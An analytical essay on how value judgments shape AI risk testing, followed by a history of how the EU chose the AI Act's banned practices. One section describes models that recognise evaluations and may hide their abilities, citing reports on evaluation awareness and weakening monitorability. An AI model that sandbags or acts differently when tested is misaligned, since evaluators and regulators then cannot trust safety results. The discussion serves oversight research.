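An authority that tests an image generator for fake nudes has to decide how many failures are too many, and it can't settle that by measurement. Supporters of the fourth view think every test involves choices like this, often where nobody notices a moral question. Someone decides which harms to look for, how hard to look, and how much doubt to tolerate before calling a system safe. Supporters also think people who try to decide whether a capability should exist before they have any evidence of what it does are mostly guessing, so neither judgement nor testing can come first.

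### How sure is sure enough

The standard argument that values enter science comes from the philosopher Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never puts a hypothesis beyond all doubt, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared the claim that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. The claim about the drug needs much more evidence. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

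Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses at all. They can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. Anthropic stated only that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. Jeffrey would presumably have wanted it to publish its private central estimate as well, which was just below two. Brinsa notes METR's suggestion that even "roughly two" would have been more informative.

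Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted a hypothesis about what the probability is. Heather Douglas gave a more practical answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using studies of dioxin, an industrial contaminant. In the 1970s, toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed dioxin to rats and examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. A pathologist working for the US Environmental Protection Agency reread the slides in 1980, and a panel paid for by the paper industry reread them in 1990 and counted far fewer cancers. Some slides are borderline, and an expert who calls them cancer will tend to overstate the danger, while one who calls them harmless will tend to understate it. Any probability that a regulator later calculates from the counts depends on that choice.

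In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas allows values to help decide how much evidence is enough, but not to serve as evidence. A pathologist may read borderline slides cautiously because cancer is serious, but she may not count an extra tumour because she dislikes the chemical company. The distinction is sound, but outsiders will find it hard to enforce because the cautious pathologist and the biased one could hand in the same count.

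Rudner and Douglas show that testers need values to conclude that a model can help someone make a weapon, because testers must judge how bad a wrong conclusion would be. That judgment doesn't determine whether a capability should exist once everyone is sure what it does, so supporters of the fourth view sometimes claim more than this argument supports.

### Questions too big for an experiment

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, described a different limit in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972). Some factual questions sound scientific, but scientists cannot answer them. Weinberg considered a dose of radiation expected to raise the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent. He calculated that researchers would need about 8 billion mice to detect that increase with 95 per cent confidence, and 195 million even with 60 per cent confidence. Rare accidents raise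 the same difficulty, because nobody can run a thousand reactors for ten thousand years to count the accidents.

How likely a mass-casualty biological attack is in any given year is a question of this type. Thirty years without an attack would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the chance had been below about 10 per cent a year. A regulator that wanted to hold the added risk to 1 in 10,000 could never confirm from the record that it had succeeded. Weinberg thought that scientists had a duty to say where their knowledge ended, so that the public could take over the argument from there. Supporters of the fourth view go further and doubt that there is a clear point at which scientists can hand the argument over.

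The Collingridge dilemma makes matters worse. People know least about a technology when it is easiest to stop, and by the time its effects are plain, it has become part of so many other things that changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's cases was lead in petrol. Refineries and car engines had developed around the additive, so removing it meant altering both.

Collingridge thought that decisions about technology are nearly always made in ignorance, so he recommended choosing options whose mistakes people can notice soon and correct easily, rather than either deciding early or waiting. A company that offers a model only through its own servers follows this advice in one respect, because it can withdraw the model. The advice is much less useful when every option is hard to reverse, or when a mistake would take a generation to appear, as it might with heritable genome editing.

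### From two stages to repeated rounds

American regulators first tried to separate scientific assessment from policy decisions. In 1983 the National Research Council, the working arm of the US National Academies, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. It distinguished risk assessment, in which scientists estimate how much harm something does, from risk management, in which officials decide what to do about it. The assessors would identify a hazard, work out how the harm varies with the dose, estimate how many people are exposed and to how much, and combine the results. Critics had accused agencies of bending the science to fit decisions they had already made, and the separation was meant to make that harder.

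The committee behind the 1983 report knew the line was imperfect. When a chemical gives rats cancer at high doses, the data don't show what it does to people at low doses, so an assessor has to make assumptions. The committee wanted agencies to write down which assumptions they would use, and it opposed moving the scientists into a separate organisation.

Thirteen years later, another committee of the council proposed a different model in *Understanding Risk* (1996). Officials, scientists and the people affected would first define the problem together. Scientists would then analyse it, and the whole group would discuss what the results meant, which might raise new questions for the scientists. Suppose the residents of a town with a planned incinerator care about asthma, house prices and whether anyone will listen to them. A study that measures only the risk of cancer will not help the town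 decide, however good it is.

In AI, companies usually do this first stage by themselves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the planning that comes before analysis in the usual risk management standards. This planning determines which impacts get attention, whom the company consults, how it measures success and how much risk it will accept. By the time evaluators start work, their employer or client has made most of the choices that the 1996 committee wanted to open to the people affected.

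Repeated deliberation also takes a long time and favours groups that can afford to send someone to every meeting. A more serious objection is that a body which always expects to know more next year may never have a reason to refuse. Each round of testing also brings the project closer to the point at which Collingridge thought controlling a technology became expensive. The 1996 model avoids this problem only if someone sets a date for the decision and has the power to refuse.

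### The choices inside a laboratory trial

The largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology illustrates how many choices a test contains. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates and all with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the latest chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the web. The other 76 had only the web, with AI tools blocked.

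The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. Whether the result shows that the models were safe depends on five choices that someone had to make before or during the trial.

One choice was which threat to test. Hong and colleagues tested a novice working alone, not a trained virologist or a government laboratory, and they left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Companies choose differently. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the thresholds for hacking that developers had published by 2025. Amazon considered a moderately skilled attacker. Magic, a start-up, included an expert whose costs fall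 at least tenfold with the model's help. Meta started from outcomes, such as widespread economic damage through automated scams. A model could cross one of these thresholds and stay well short of another, so a company that chooses the threat also chooses which victims its test is meant to protect.

Choosing a comparison group also means deciding how much help each developer is responsible for, which is not a question of biology. The control group had no AI, so any gap between the groups would show all the help the chatbots gave. If the control group had used last year's chatbots, the gap would probably have been smaller, and the new models would have looked safer without being any different. Amazon's threshold works somewhat like this, because it counts only help beyond what other public research or tools provide. If developers answer only for the help each new model adds, a series of models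 could each pass while their combined help grew very large. But if developers answer for the total, one can fail because of what its competitors have already released.

Evaluators also decide how much effort to put into elicitation, or drawing out a model's abilities. Hong and colleagues used models without the usual safety classifiers and gave every participant four hours of training with chatbots. Even so, 40 per cent of the chatbot group never uploaded a picture for the AI to examine, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot. People planning an attack might practise for months. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

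More effort doesn't always reveal the limit of what a model can do. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities without writing more hard tasks. METR still judged, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

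Hong and colleagues had some choice over what counted as success. After the trial, they lowered the amount of virus required in one task to a fifth of the original figure, because the materials they had supplied limited how much anyone could make. They did this before learning who had used chatbots, so they could not have chosen the new figure to favour either group. They could also have measured progress instead of completed work. Chatbot users were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A government worried about an attacker who has a year to work would care more about progress on those steps than about who finished within eight weeks.

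The last choice is how much error to tolerate. Hong and colleagues chose the size of their trial by assuming that 18.8 per cent of the web group and 40.4 per cent of the chatbot group would complete the central tasks. So few people did that, by their later calculation, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of the chatbot group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the web group. The p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if chatbots made no difference, was 0.059. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so this one was not quite significant. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, and the p-value was 0.025. The convention guards against false alarms, which is sensible in a drug trial,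 where a false alarm may mean selling a useless medicine. In a test for dangerous abilities, missing a real effect may be the worse mistake, and Rudner would have wanted the testers to set the threshold with that in mind.

When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that chatbots made success in a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the chatbots may have slightly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it. The trial is good evidence that in mid-2025 high scores on written biology tests overstated how much a chatbot could help a beginner in the lab. It is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are much more capable.

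### Putting a price on mistakes

Suppose evaluators are testing a new model that might be able to give serious help with a biological weapon. Based on similar models, they think the chance that it can is 20 per cent. Their test catches 80 per cent of models that have the capability and wrongly flags 10 per cent of those that don't. The test does not flag the new model.

Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the capability, and 40 of those would pass the test. Of the 800 harmless models, 720 would pass. So 40 of the 760 passing models would be dangerous, and the probability *q* that this one has the capability is about 5 per cent.

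Whether 5 per cent is low enough depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, which means treating a harmless model as dangerous, with lost sales and delayed medical research. Let *M* be the cost of a miss. If the regulator clears the model, the expected cost is *qM*. If it treats the model as dangerous, the expected cost is (1 − *q*)*F*. Caution is cheaper when *qM* is larger than (1 − *q*)*F*, which works out as

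*q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

One regulator thinks a miss would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, and another thinks it would be 99 times as bad.

| Cost of a miss | Cutoff for *q* | Expected cost of clearing the model | Expected cost of treating it as dangerous | Verdict at *q* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9*F* | 10% | 0.45*F* | 0.95*F* | Clear it |
| 99*F* | 1% | 4.95*F* | 0.95*F* | Treat it as dangerous |

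The regulators agree about the model, the test and the arithmetic, but they reach opposite verdicts. If the model passed two more independent tests of the same quality, *q* would fall to about 0.3 per cent and both regulators would clear it. However, no test result would show which of them had been right about the stakes.

The Bayesian networks that Jackson and colleagues propose can improve the estimate of *q*. These diagrams link the separate estimates behind a risk, so that new evidence about one updates the rest. A critic could then see exactly which assumption to challenge. For instance, if the evaluators had started from a 5 per cent chance instead of 20, the same single pass would have left *q* at about 1.2 per cent. Even with a better estimate of *q*, someone still has to choose *F* and *M*.

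Choosing *F* involves part of the permission decision, because the loss from a false alarm includes the benefits people miss out on when a harmless model stays off the market. A regulator who set *M* at nine times *F* and then decided those benefits were worth only half as much would have to lower the cutoff from 10 per cent to about 5.3. Someone who saw no legitimate use for the capability would set *F* at zero, which would also lower the cutoff to zero, so any chance of danger would be too much.

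Some objections don't involve *q*. Suppose a trade unionist opposes mood-reading software in call centres because she thinks it violates workers' dignity to have a machine search their voices for feelings they have chosen not to show. Her objection doesn't depend on how likely the program is to make mistakes or leak data. An economist could include it as a fixed cost that arises whenever an employer uses the program. If that cost were larger than *F*, the formula would lead to refusal even at a *q* of zero, so test results couldn't change the decision. She would probably object to this treatment too, because a large enough benefit can outweigh a cost.

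### When a model suspects a test

The calculation above assumed that a dangerous model would perform as well as it could in the test. Suppose that half of the dangerous models recognise any test of this kind and hide what they can do. A test that used to catch 80 per cent of dangerous models now catches 40 per cent, so 120 dangerous models pass, and *q* after a pass is about 14 per cent. Both regulators would now treat the model as dangerous. Further tests don't help, because the models that hide their abilities pass every time, and *q* would still be about 15 per cent after three passes.

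Evaluators have reason to worry about this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. An alignment evaluation examines how a model tends to behave, such as whether it would deceive its users or sabotage their work, rather than what it is able to do. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

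A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave any differently, but evaluators can't be sure that its good behavior would continue in real work. They could make their tests more realistic, though a capable model may keep finding differences. They could also rely more on watching models in use, but Taylor and colleagues find that this kind of oversight is getting harder.

The same doubt affects Anthropic's estimate of how dangerous its models are. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were, and thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

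In that report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) as low, up from very low, though it acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support the earlier rating. It argued that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe in many of the remaining cases.

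METR assessed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of confidence in Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

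So the company and its reviewers gave the same rating for different reasons, and the difference will matter soon. If the risk is low mainly because the models can't yet do enough damage, each more capable model weakens that reason. Evaluators will then have to rely more on alignment tests, just as models are becoming more likely to suspect they are being tested.

When the evidence is inadequate, someone has to use judgment to rate a risk as low, and outsiders can seldom see how they did so. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that much of the talk about auditing AI companies is "putting the cart before the horse", because the companies don't make structured claims that an auditor could verify. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well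 on the published tests. METR had similar trouble in its work on faster AI research, and reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

This is a problem for the fourth view in particular. If values affect every test, people who disagree with a result need to see where values affected it. Douglas's distinction between weighing evidence cautiously and distorting it is little help to a reader who has only the final rating.

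### What still has to come first

Part of a permission decision has to wait for testing, because many good reasons for refusing a technology come from test results. The American cities that banned facial recognition in 2020 could draw on federal measurements of how much more often the software misidentified Black and Asian faces. The ratio of *M* to *F* also depends on evidence, since people must know roughly what a capability can do before they can judge how bad a miss would be.

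The trade unionist's objection avoids this difficulty. She needs to know what the software is for, but not how well it works, so she loses nothing by deciding before anyone tests it. If a legislature objects for the same reason, waiting for test results only gives employers time to buy the software.

For objections that do depend on risk, the ratio of possible losses should be set before the test result is known, for the same reason that organisers of drug trials set their stopping rules in advance. A regulator that already knows *q* is 5 per cent can get either verdict by choosing a convenient ratio. The ratio can still be changed for the next model, after a public argument about why. But whoever sets it in advance has made a value judgement that no test of the present model could have supplied.

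The order of judging and testing matters most when the full test would create the thing people fear, as with heritable editing. Collingridge's advice suggests that doing both together makes sense when mistakes show up quickly and can be undone. A fault in a program that ranks job applicants can harm many people, but an employer can find it by checking the program's decisions and then switch the program off. Evaluators can delete a dangerous model too, but if someone might steal it or it might do damage first, the decision whether to build it has to come before training begins.

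## How the European Union chose which AI practices to ban

The EU took six years to write its original list of prohibited AI practices, from June 2018, when the Commission appointed an expert group, to June 2024, when Parliament and the Council signed the AI Act. Advisers had the first say in which practices to allow, followed by Commission officials and then elected politicians. Some cited evidence about how well the systems worked, but the EU banned most of the practices because of their effect on people's rights.

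### The expert group's red lines

The group's 52 members were to write voluntary ethics guidelines for people who build and use AI, and then recommend policies to governments. Early on, the group asked Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the fashion retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", things nobody in Europe should do with AI. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the two men held workshops and came back with several, including research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens as in China, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

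By the time the public saw a draft in December 2018, the red lines had become "critical concerns". *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), by the High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), introduced them with a notice that members had not agreed how far these areas raised concerns. Most of Metzinger's subjects were still there, in softer terms. The group wanted "proportionate" use of identification technology and better ways for people to consent to it. It wrote that large-scale scoring of citizens by public authorities endangered freedom and autonomy, especially when disproportionate or without a stated purpose. For scoring in a limited area of life, such as schools or driving licences, it asked for a transparent procedure and, ideally, a way to opt out. The group had largely stopped asking whether governments should score people and was asking how they could do it acceptably.

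The final guidelines came out in April 2019, after more than 500 people commented on the draft. The critical concerns remained, but only "in very general terms", according to DataEthics' *A human-centric approach to AI*. A passage on long-term risks, such as artificial consciousness and AI that improves itself without supervision, shrank to a hint in a footnote.

The group also added a stricter section on trade-offs, because commenters had asked what to do when ethical principles conflict. According to this section, quoted by Smuha (2019) in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and a system "should not proceed in that form" if nobody can find an ethically acceptable trade-off. Metzinger acknowledged this wording in slides on the European Parliament's website, but complained that the guidelines had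 no non-negotiable red lines left. His complaint is fair, because the guidelines let each company decide whether its own trade-off was acceptable.

#### Who removed them

Metzinger blamed industry. Of the 52 members, 23 came from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Klöver and Fanta put the figure at 26, half the group, when lobby associations are included. By their count, the group had only four ethicists, alongside ten consumer and civil rights organisations. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* adds that at least nine of the academics and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies, though a university's funding doesn't show how its professors argued in meetings.

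Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, said more specifically that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the lobby association DigitalEurope, had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl did not comment on this to Klöver and Fanta, but she defended the group's work as balanced in a May 2019 WIRED article, reprinted by the Michael Dukakis Institute as *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI*. The article also quotes a public comment from Microsoft, which DigitalEurope represented, praising the group for choosing "concerns" over "red lines". The comment shows that Microsoft welcomed the change, but not that Microsoft caused it.

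Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, gives a different account. The rules called for consensus, with a vote only if consensus failed, so in her view no set of members could impose its opinions on the rest. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissent, but nobody did, including Metzinger. She also says that members often did not divide by employer on the most controversial points. The dispute over long-term risks supports her. Klöver and Fanta report that it was the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi who threatened to withdraw if those concerns stayed in.

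Both accounts can be true. A consensus rule stops companies from forcing a text through, but it also helps them keep things out of it. Members who disagree can accept a vague concern more easily than a prohibition. The industry members could block a red line without a majority if enough people objected to prevent agreement before the deadline, which was nine months after the first meeting.

The same group's policy recommendations, delivered in June 2019, complicate Metzinger's story. ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by three of the group's members, lists a ban on AI-enabled mass scoring of individuals first. The group also advised governments to define red lines in dialogue with stakeholders and to refrain from mass surveillance. VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019) quotes the group's warning that a pervasive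 surveillance system would be "extremely dangerous". Fanny Hidvégi, a member from the digital rights group Access Now, still found the document unclear about red lines, according to Access Now's *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts*.

So a group that would not draw red lines for companies was willing to recommend at least one to governments. A likely reason is that few European firms made money from scoring whole populations, whereas several sold products that a red line on automatic facial identification would have affected.

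### From advice to a proposal

In an April 2019 article, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger wrote that realistically only the next Commission could draw convincing red lines. The new Commission took office that December. A leaked draft of its white paper on AI included the option of banning facial recognition in public places for three to five years while officials worked out how to assess and manage the risks. The Commission dropped the idea from the version it published in February 2020 and called for a public debate. In the consultation that followed, 28 per cent of respondents wanted a general ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces.

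*Civil society call for the introduction of red lines* (January 2021), an open letter to the Commission from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, and its allies, argued that any law based on fundamental rights must include limits on what AI may do.

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained four bans. Two covered systems that cause physical or psychological harm, either by influencing people in ways they cannot perceive or by exploiting weaknesses due to age or disability. The other two covered social scoring by public authorities and live biometric identification by the police. The Council, which represents the national governments, adopted its position in December 2022, and Parliament adopted its own in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Negotiators agreed on a common text in December 2023 after three days of talks.

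Parliament's position brought in the other four original bans. They cover predicting crimes by profiling people, inferring emotions at work and in education, sorting people by their biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation, and building facial recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. Clearview AI, an American company, had already built such a database from billions of photographs, and in 2022 the Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each fined it €20 million.

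### Three practices in the negotiations

The three institutions started far apart on some practices and close together on others.

| Practice | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Ban for public authorities | Ban for private bodies too | Ban for private bodies too | Ban for private bodies too |
| Crime prediction by profiling | Allowed as high-risk | Allowed as high-risk | Ban | Ban if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality |
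| Live facial recognition by police | Ban with three exceptions | Ban with wider exceptions | Ban without exceptions | Ban with three exceptions and a shorter list of crimes |

Commission officials continued to influence the bans after the law passed. In February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply, they published well over a hundred pages of guidelines on what the eight prohibitions mean. The guidelines do not bind courts, but companies and national authorities are likely to follow them until a judge disagrees.

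#### Social scoring

The Act bans evaluating or classifying people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, only if the resulting score leads to certain kinds of unfavourable treatment. The treatment must be unjustified, out of proportion to what the person did, or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. A bank can still score loan applicants on their income and debts. The Commission's guidelines give the example of an insurer that unlawfully uses unrelated spending data from a bank to set the price of someone's life insurance.

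The institutions disagreed little about social scoring. The recital says that scoring can exclude whole groups and violate dignity and equality, but it cites no study. People had in mind China's social credit system, which was less unified than many Europeans supposed. There was also evidence from within the EU. In February 2020, a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, because the law behind it did not adequately protect people's privacy. The Dutch tax authority had also wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk model that included nationality as a factor. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

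The Dutch cases show that scoring by a public authority can ruin people's lives, but they involved detecting fraud, a purpose most people accept. The ban may not have covered either system. A court would have to decide whether the data came from an unrelated setting, or whether the treatment was disproportionate.

#### Crime prediction by profiling

Crime prediction is the clearest case of lawmakers refusing to let compliance testing decide whether a system could be used. Under the Commission's proposal, software that estimated whether a person would commit a crime was high-risk, so police could have used it once it passed a conformity assessment. The Council agreed. In April 2022 Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, proposed to ban it. They argued that it violated human dignity and the presumption of innocence and carried a particular risk of discrimination.

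The campaign group Fair Trials supplied evidence about discrimination in *Automating Injustice* (2021), which described systems such as Amsterdam's Top600, a list of young people whom the authorities considered likely to commit serious crimes. The report argued that police records reflect where the police have looked for crime, so software trained on those records directs the police back to the same people.

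The recital in the final Act relies more on principle. It says that people should be judged on their actual behaviour, and never on a prediction based solely on factors such as their nationality, birthplace, number of children, debts or type of car. This objection would apply even if the predictions were accurate, whereas better data might answer Fair Trials' objection.

Governments won a significant concession in return. The ban covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. It exempts software that helps an officer assess someone whom objective facts already link to a crime. Systems that combine a profile with other information are classed as high-risk, so they need a conformity assessment instead. The guidelines also exclude from the ban most software that predicts where crimes will happen, because it doesn't assess individuals. A police force that wants to keep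 using prediction therefore has considerable room to redesign its system so that the ban doesn't apply.

#### Live facial recognition by police

The Commission, the Council and Parliament all accepted a ban on live facial recognition in public places, but only Parliament wanted one without exceptions. The centre-right European People's Party tried to restore exceptions when the full Parliament voted, but lost.

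The final Act lets the police use the technology to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life. They may also use it to find suspects in serious crimes, and the institutions argued longest about which crimes to include. The Commission proposed 32 types of offence, provided the maximum sentence was at least three years. The Council wanted to add any other offence with a maximum of at least five years. The Act lists 16 offences, including murder, rape and armed robbery but not shoplifting, and requires a maximum sentence of at least four years.

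Several bodies now share the decision to permit use. EU lawmakers set the outer limit. Each national parliament must pass a law before its police can use the technology, and it may allow less than the Act does, or nothing. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. A court or independent authority then approves each use, although in an emergency the police can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours. The Act classifies searching recorded footage afterwards as high-risk and sets lighter conditions for it. The European Parliament had wanted to ban most such searches.

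Lawmakers could draw on more test results for this practice than for the others. In 2019 Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex reviewed trials by London's police and could verify only 8 of 42 matches as correct. In March 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested newer software for the police. With a watchlist of 10,000 faces, the software wrongly flagged about 1 in 6,000 people who walked past. The laboratory found no significant difference between ethnic groups at the setting the police normally used.

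Parliament voted for a total ban three months later. The recital first says that live identification can make a large part of the population feel constantly watched and discourage people from assembling, and then mentions technical errors and biased results. As in San Francisco, those first harms don't depend on the software making mistakes, so better accuracy would not have changed many minds. The recital gives no figures for the benefits, such as how many missing children the police might find. The final round of talks was private, so outsiders can't tell what evidence, if any, persuaded Parliament to accept the exceptions. Parliament appears to have accepted some police use in return for bans that governments had not asked for.

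### Two lists and two ways to change them

The Act makes the high-risk list in Annex III much easier to change than the bans. The Commission can amend the list without a new law, though it must follow written criteria. It does so by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within about three months.

A new use can be added to the list only if it falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. The Commission must consider factors including the system's purpose, how widely people are likely to use it, the kind of data involved and the harm it has done so far. To remove a use, the Commission must show that it no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not reduce overall protection. The Commission can therefore add or remove a use on the basis of test results and accident records, without a new law.

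Only legislation can change Article 5, and the Act contains no criteria for doing so. The EU treaties partly explain this, because they let lawmakers delegate only the non-essential parts of a law, and it is hard to argue that a ban on a whole practice is non-essential. There is also a democratic reason for requiring legislation, since the Commission could otherwise outlaw a product that Parliament had deliberately chosen not to ban.

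The disadvantage is that the list of bans is slow to change. In November 2021 a large coalition of civil society groups asked for a way to update the bans as easily as the high-risk list, but lawmakers did not provide one. The two bans on sexual images took about eight months from the Commission's proposal for the Omnibus to publication. That is fast for EU legislation, and the bans were part of a package that governments wanted to pass quickly for other reasons.

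A provider of a high-risk product can gather evidence that the product has become safe and ask the Commission to take that use off the high-risk list. The provider of a prohibited product would have to persuade a majority of lawmakers to lift the ban, however good its results.

### The first yearly review

Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to consider once a year whether either list needs to change. The first result was the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), dated 20 May 2026, more than 21 months after the Act came into force. Since the Act has no criteria for reviewing the bans, officials inferred some from the law's rationale. They settled on at least two conditions, both of which a proposal must meet:

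1. New or emerging AI practices undermine EU values or fundamental rights, and the current bans do not cover them.
2. A gap remains even after other EU laws are taken into account.

They also wrote that a review may be warranted when there is "substantial evidence" of such practices and the practices are especially harmful and abusive.

#### What governments and the public asked for

The Commission consulted national governments in May and June 2025. Most of those at the relevant meeting saw no need to change the bans, and nine said the same in writing. They pointed out that the bans had applied only since February and that nobody could enforce them until August 2026, so there was little experience to judge them by.

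One government asked the Commission to consider banning AI systems meant for making or spreading malware that could damage critical infrastructure, break into databases or threaten people's rights. The Commission decided that existing laws seemed to cover these risks well enough, citing EU cybersecurity legislation and a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems. It marked the subject for monitoring.

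This was a reasonable use of the second condition, though that judgment depends on what one expects a ban to do. The 2013 directive requires countries to punish people who attack computer systems or who make and supply tools designed mainly for such attacks. It was not written with general-purpose models in mind, and a company whose model writes malware among many other things has not designed it mainly for that purpose. The suggested ban would have had the same limit, because it covered only systems intended for malware. The government suggested it more than a year before OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in one of its models. The next review will have to consider the subject when much more capable systems are in circulation.

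The European Commission also held a public consultation in the summer of 2025 and received 547 responses, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil society organisations. Just over 10 per cent proposed new prohibitions, and most respondents did not ask to remove any. Officials counted everyone who had left the question blank as satisfied, and concluded that a significant number of people thought the list was sufficient. The consultation was mainly about the high-risk rules, however, so many respondents may have had no opinion on the bans.

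Several respondents wanted a ban on emotion recognition in sensitive settings such as migration, where the Act allows it as a high-risk use. The Commission declined for the time being, citing a lack of empirical evidence that the high-risk rules fail to protect people's rights. Respondents could not have provided that evidence, because the rules did not yet apply. Lawmakers have since postponed them to December 2027.

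The standard was also stricter than the one lawmakers had used for the original bans. Parliament banned crime prediction without waiting to see whether conformity assessment would make it acceptable. Someone who objects on principle to emotion recognition at borders would say that the same reasoning applies there, and that no record of accidents is needed. The Commission may have been right to leave that judgement to politicians, but then saying so would have been clearer than asking for evidence.

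#### What the incident records showed

Officials looked for evidence of actual harm in a database of media reports of AI incidents, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They sorted all 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, such as copyright and data protection. About a tenth concerned AI in regulated products, mainly medical devices and self-driving vehicles. Others involved unlabelled deepfakes, or risks that had not yet harmed anyone.

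That left around 30 per cent, or a little over 1,100 incidents, for closer study. About two thirds of these were relevant to the bans, and the rest to the high-risk list. The Commission admitted that the database was incomplete and unverified, that many incidents happened outside Europe, and that the summaries were often too short to classify. For these reasons it used phrases such as "a considerable number" instead of exact shares for most categories. The media also report visible harms, such as a fake nude picture of a schoolgirl, more often than hidden ones. A person turned away at a border because of a hidden score may never learn that the score existed.

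Two problems stood out among the incidents related to the bans. One was scams and financial fraud, which officials thought the existing bans on manipulation and exploitation might cover if the financial harm was significant. The other was systems that generate sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. Officials found that the existing bans did not apply to these systems, because they do not manipulate their victims into harmful behaviour.

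The Commission found a "potential regulatory gap" for child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. It judged it too early to assess other practices and asked national authorities to watch for misuse as they began to enforce the law. It flagged subjects including emotion recognition, addictive design and AI companions for later reviews. The next assessment is due in 2026.

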